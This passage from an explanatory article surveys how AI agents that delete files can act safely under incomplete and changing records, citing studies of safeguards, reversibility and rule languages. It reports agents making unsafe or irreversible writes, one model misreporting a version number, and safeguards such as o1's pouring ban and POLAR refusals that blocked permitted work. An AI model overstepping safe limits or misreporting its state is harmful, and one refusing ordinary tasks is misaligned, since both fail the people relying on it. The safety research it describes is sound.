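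He proposes that an agent apply a default unless it knows something relevant that counts against it. A bend in a copper wire is irrelevant to whether the wire conducts electricity, but being under water is relevant. A good theory of relevance might help the agent decide what a case number in a file name means. It wouldn't help with a relevant order in somebody's inbox, because the agent doesn't know about the order.

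### Complete facts

*Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) describes local completeness, which requires an agent to have complete knowledge of the predicates in the question it is answering, rather than of everything. The paper calls the full closed-world assumption undesirable for robotics.

In the repaired program, designers can work out which predicates need complete records. The agent may delete a file if it can't derive that the file is suspected, under hold or abnormal with respect to deletion. A missing fact about any of these can create a permission, as can a missing record of a case number or warning, since those make a file suspected. The records of which files are temporary, and which the department has reviewed or cleared, must be correct but need not be complete, because a missing entry there only prevents a deletion.

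The list of safety conditions must also be complete. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a stored file or revoking somebody's access, while another process changed the data. One safeguard rechecked a list of safety conditions at the moment of writing. With the full list, it allowed no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted decisions on a real database when the list covered the hazard. The researchers also tested five hazards outside the list, and all five got through. In a simulator, removing one condition from the list made 3.3% to 8.3% of decisions unsafe, depending on the model and the condition.

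In these tests the database always matched the facts, so the results show what happens when the rules omit a condition. They don't measure how often a company's records are missing a hold.

### Current facts

A complete record can go out of date within hours. In a theoretical position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Designers can compare a plan with the policy in advance, but they can't know what state the world will be in when the agent acts.

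Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the agent's check and its write, and 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. This shows that checking before writing gives no protection against a change in between, though the test didn't measure how often such changes happen in practice.

If the agent checks that an action is safe as part of the write itself, the record can't change between the check and the write. The table compares three versions of this check. A harmless change is one that leaves the action safe, such as a new audit note on a record.

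| The write goes ahead only if | Unsafe writes | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record has not changed since the agent read it | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| the listed safety conditions are still true | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The second check compares version numbers, and its safety depends on where the agent's number comes from. When the software used the number the language model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions were unsafe. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the software used the number it had recorded itself, there were no unsafe writes.

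For the file store, this means checking for a hold and deleting the file in a single database operation. If the legal department keeps its holds in a separate system, the two systems have to coordinate, or a hold can still arrive between the check and the deletion.

Designers shouldn't leave it to a language model to decide when to repeat a lookup. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave models conversations in which time had passed since the last lookup, and compared their decisions about whether to look again with people's views. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better, but *STT-Arena* (2026) reports that one of the main failures is continuing with a plan after the situation has changed.

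### Irreversible acts

Nonmonotonic reasoning lets an agent take back a belief, but the agent may be unable to undo an action based on it. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always restore a language model agent's earlier beliefs by cutting back its context, but it can undo only some of the agent's actions. McCarthy wrote that circumscription doesn't weigh evidence and is appropriate when the information permits "snap decisions". An agent should therefore need more than a conclusion reached by circumscription before it deletes the only copy of a file.

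One option is to make the act reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can restore that state without anybody else's help.
- No outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

An agent that moves f1 to a holding folder for 60 days, instead of deleting it, can meet all three conditions. An order that arrives in the afternoon still protects the file. The final deletion needs the same evidence as before, but the department has had 60 days to report the hold. During that time, the file keeps using disk space that the agent was supposed to free.

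Restoring a file can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy erased changes that somebody else had made after it was saved. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the software postponed the decision when they overlapped.

Their system sorts the actions an agent can take into five classes by how far they can be undone. It also uses a default, but a cautious one that treats any unrecognised action as irreversible. A rule that puts an action in a safer class should identify a specific safe form, not just check that no obviously dangerous keyword is present. This is the same principle as requiring evidence that f1 is not under hold.

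Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. But all 11 extra cases came from treating web access as a possible leak, so they provide little evidence about the value of the classes. In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The simpler rule would have asked almost as often. Nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after a refusal.

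Refusing an action outright interferes more with the agent's work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a safeguard that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. It scores the recovery plan by its weakest step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. They tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The two strongest models scored lower on both airline and retail tasks with the safeguard, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented. In the file store, such a safeguard would refuse every permanent deletion, which makes the holding folder more attractive.

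### Permission in every answer set, prohibition in any

When the facts leave several answer sets, the agent needs a standard for acting. Suppose f1, f2 and f3 are temporary, and the agent also moves old files to cheaper storage, which no rule permits or forbids in general. The program is:

- may_delete(X) ← temporary(X), not hold(X)
- ¬may_delete(X) ← hold(X)
- ¬may_move(X) ← hold(X)
- hold(f1) or hold(f2)

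It has two answer sets:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on f1 | may not delete or move | may delete | may delete |
| Hold on f2 | may delete | may not delete or move | may delete |

If a permission in one answer set were enough, the agent could delete all three files, including the protected one. If it needs the permission in every answer set, it deletes only f3.

Deletion needs no separate standard for prohibitions, because a consistent answer set can't both permit and forbid the same act, so a permission in every answer set rules out a prohibition in any of them. The standard matters for acts like moving files, which the agent may do without explicit permission. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) uses a definition under which an action is weakly compliant unless the policy entails that it is forbidden.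 Moving f1 and moving f2 are each forbidden in only one of the two answer sets, so both are weakly compliant. An agent that required only weak compliance would move both files and break the rule for one of them. If a prohibition in any answer set is enough to stop the agent, it moves only f3.

The definition works for a policy with exactly one answer set. When a policy has several answer sets, Tummala and Inclezan note that some actions are not clearly permitted, clearly forbidden or left open by the policy. Moving f1 is one such action.

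A known drawback of the stricter standard is that a vague warning stops the agent from touching any file it might refer to. Caution in general can also slow an agent. In a small example from Glaze and Inclezan, a simulated mining robot needed 14 steps to collect three ores in its safest mode, 12 in its normal mode and seven when it ignored the rules. Part of that difference comes from extra rules about dangerous locations, which apply only in the more careful modes. The argument for different standards for permissions and prohibitions is based on the consequences of the two kinds of mistake, and no experiment supports it.

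### When no rule applies

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that interrupt an agent. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. If no rule's condition is true, the action goes ahead, even if that is only because nobody wrote a rule to cover it.

With human-written rules, the system prevented a simulated household robot from taking any hazardous action in ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In tests on an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

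OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the rules itself. On new cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some failures came from rules that fitted the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples.

The results for the household robot are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were risky, and recall the share of risky actions that the rules blocked. But they also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The rules therefore failed to stop either about 4% or about 29% of the risky cases. Even 4% would be too high for an agent that deletes evidence.

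Some of o1's rules were too strict. When told to prevent harm from pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. The researchers' own rule lists things that may safely get wet and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. If someone forgets to list a houseplant, the robot won't water it. If the rule instead listed things that must stay dry, forgetting to include a laptop could let the robot ruin it. Designers can often choose which kind of list to write, and for irreversible actions they should list what is safe.

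Checking the form of an action does not establish whether the rules allow it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. However, a command that deletes f1 is valid whether or not f1 is under hold.

### Showing the assumption to a person

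Somebody in the legal department may know about a hold when the agent doesn't, so it helps if people can see the agent's assumptions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), an answer set system that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. The steps form a justification, and *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn it into ordinary language.

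For the original file store, a justification might read: "The agent may delete f1 because f1 is temporary and, with no evidence that it is under hold, there is no evidence that it is abnormal." When the designers tried to trace a wrongful deletion back through the rules, they found no false sentence to correct. With the justification, they can at least see which missing fact the agent relied on.

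The system can also leave a question open. In an example from Tudor and colleagues, a family claims the legal status of a large family, but its documents may be invalid. The program uses any evidence for or against the claim. If there is none, it considers both possibilities, each in its own answer set. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, by Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), applies s(CASP) to legal rules that are ambiguous or leave an official some discretion.

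The designers of the file store could treat holds in the same way. With no evidence about f1, there would be one answer set with a hold on f1 and one without. An agent that deletes a file only if every answer set permits it would leave f1 alone and could ask the legal department whether there is a hold. It would delete the same files as an agent whose rules require evidence that there is no hold, but it could also tell the department what depends on the answer.

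How the agent handles conflicting information also matters. Tudor and colleagues describe a chatbot that checks new information against what it already has, and either discards anything inconsistent or asks the user about it. Only asking is safe for the file store, because an agent that discards inconsistent information will discard a court order that arrives after the department has cleared f1.

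Arias, Carro and colleagues tried the justifications on real applications and measured the cost of producing them, while Tudor and colleagues mostly describe existing systems. These papers don't test whether a person reading such a justification would notice a missing hold. Noticing one is harder when there are many files. Clearing a store of a million files would produce up to a million justifications with the same phrase about a lack of evidence, and somebody who approves them in bulk has not checked for holds.
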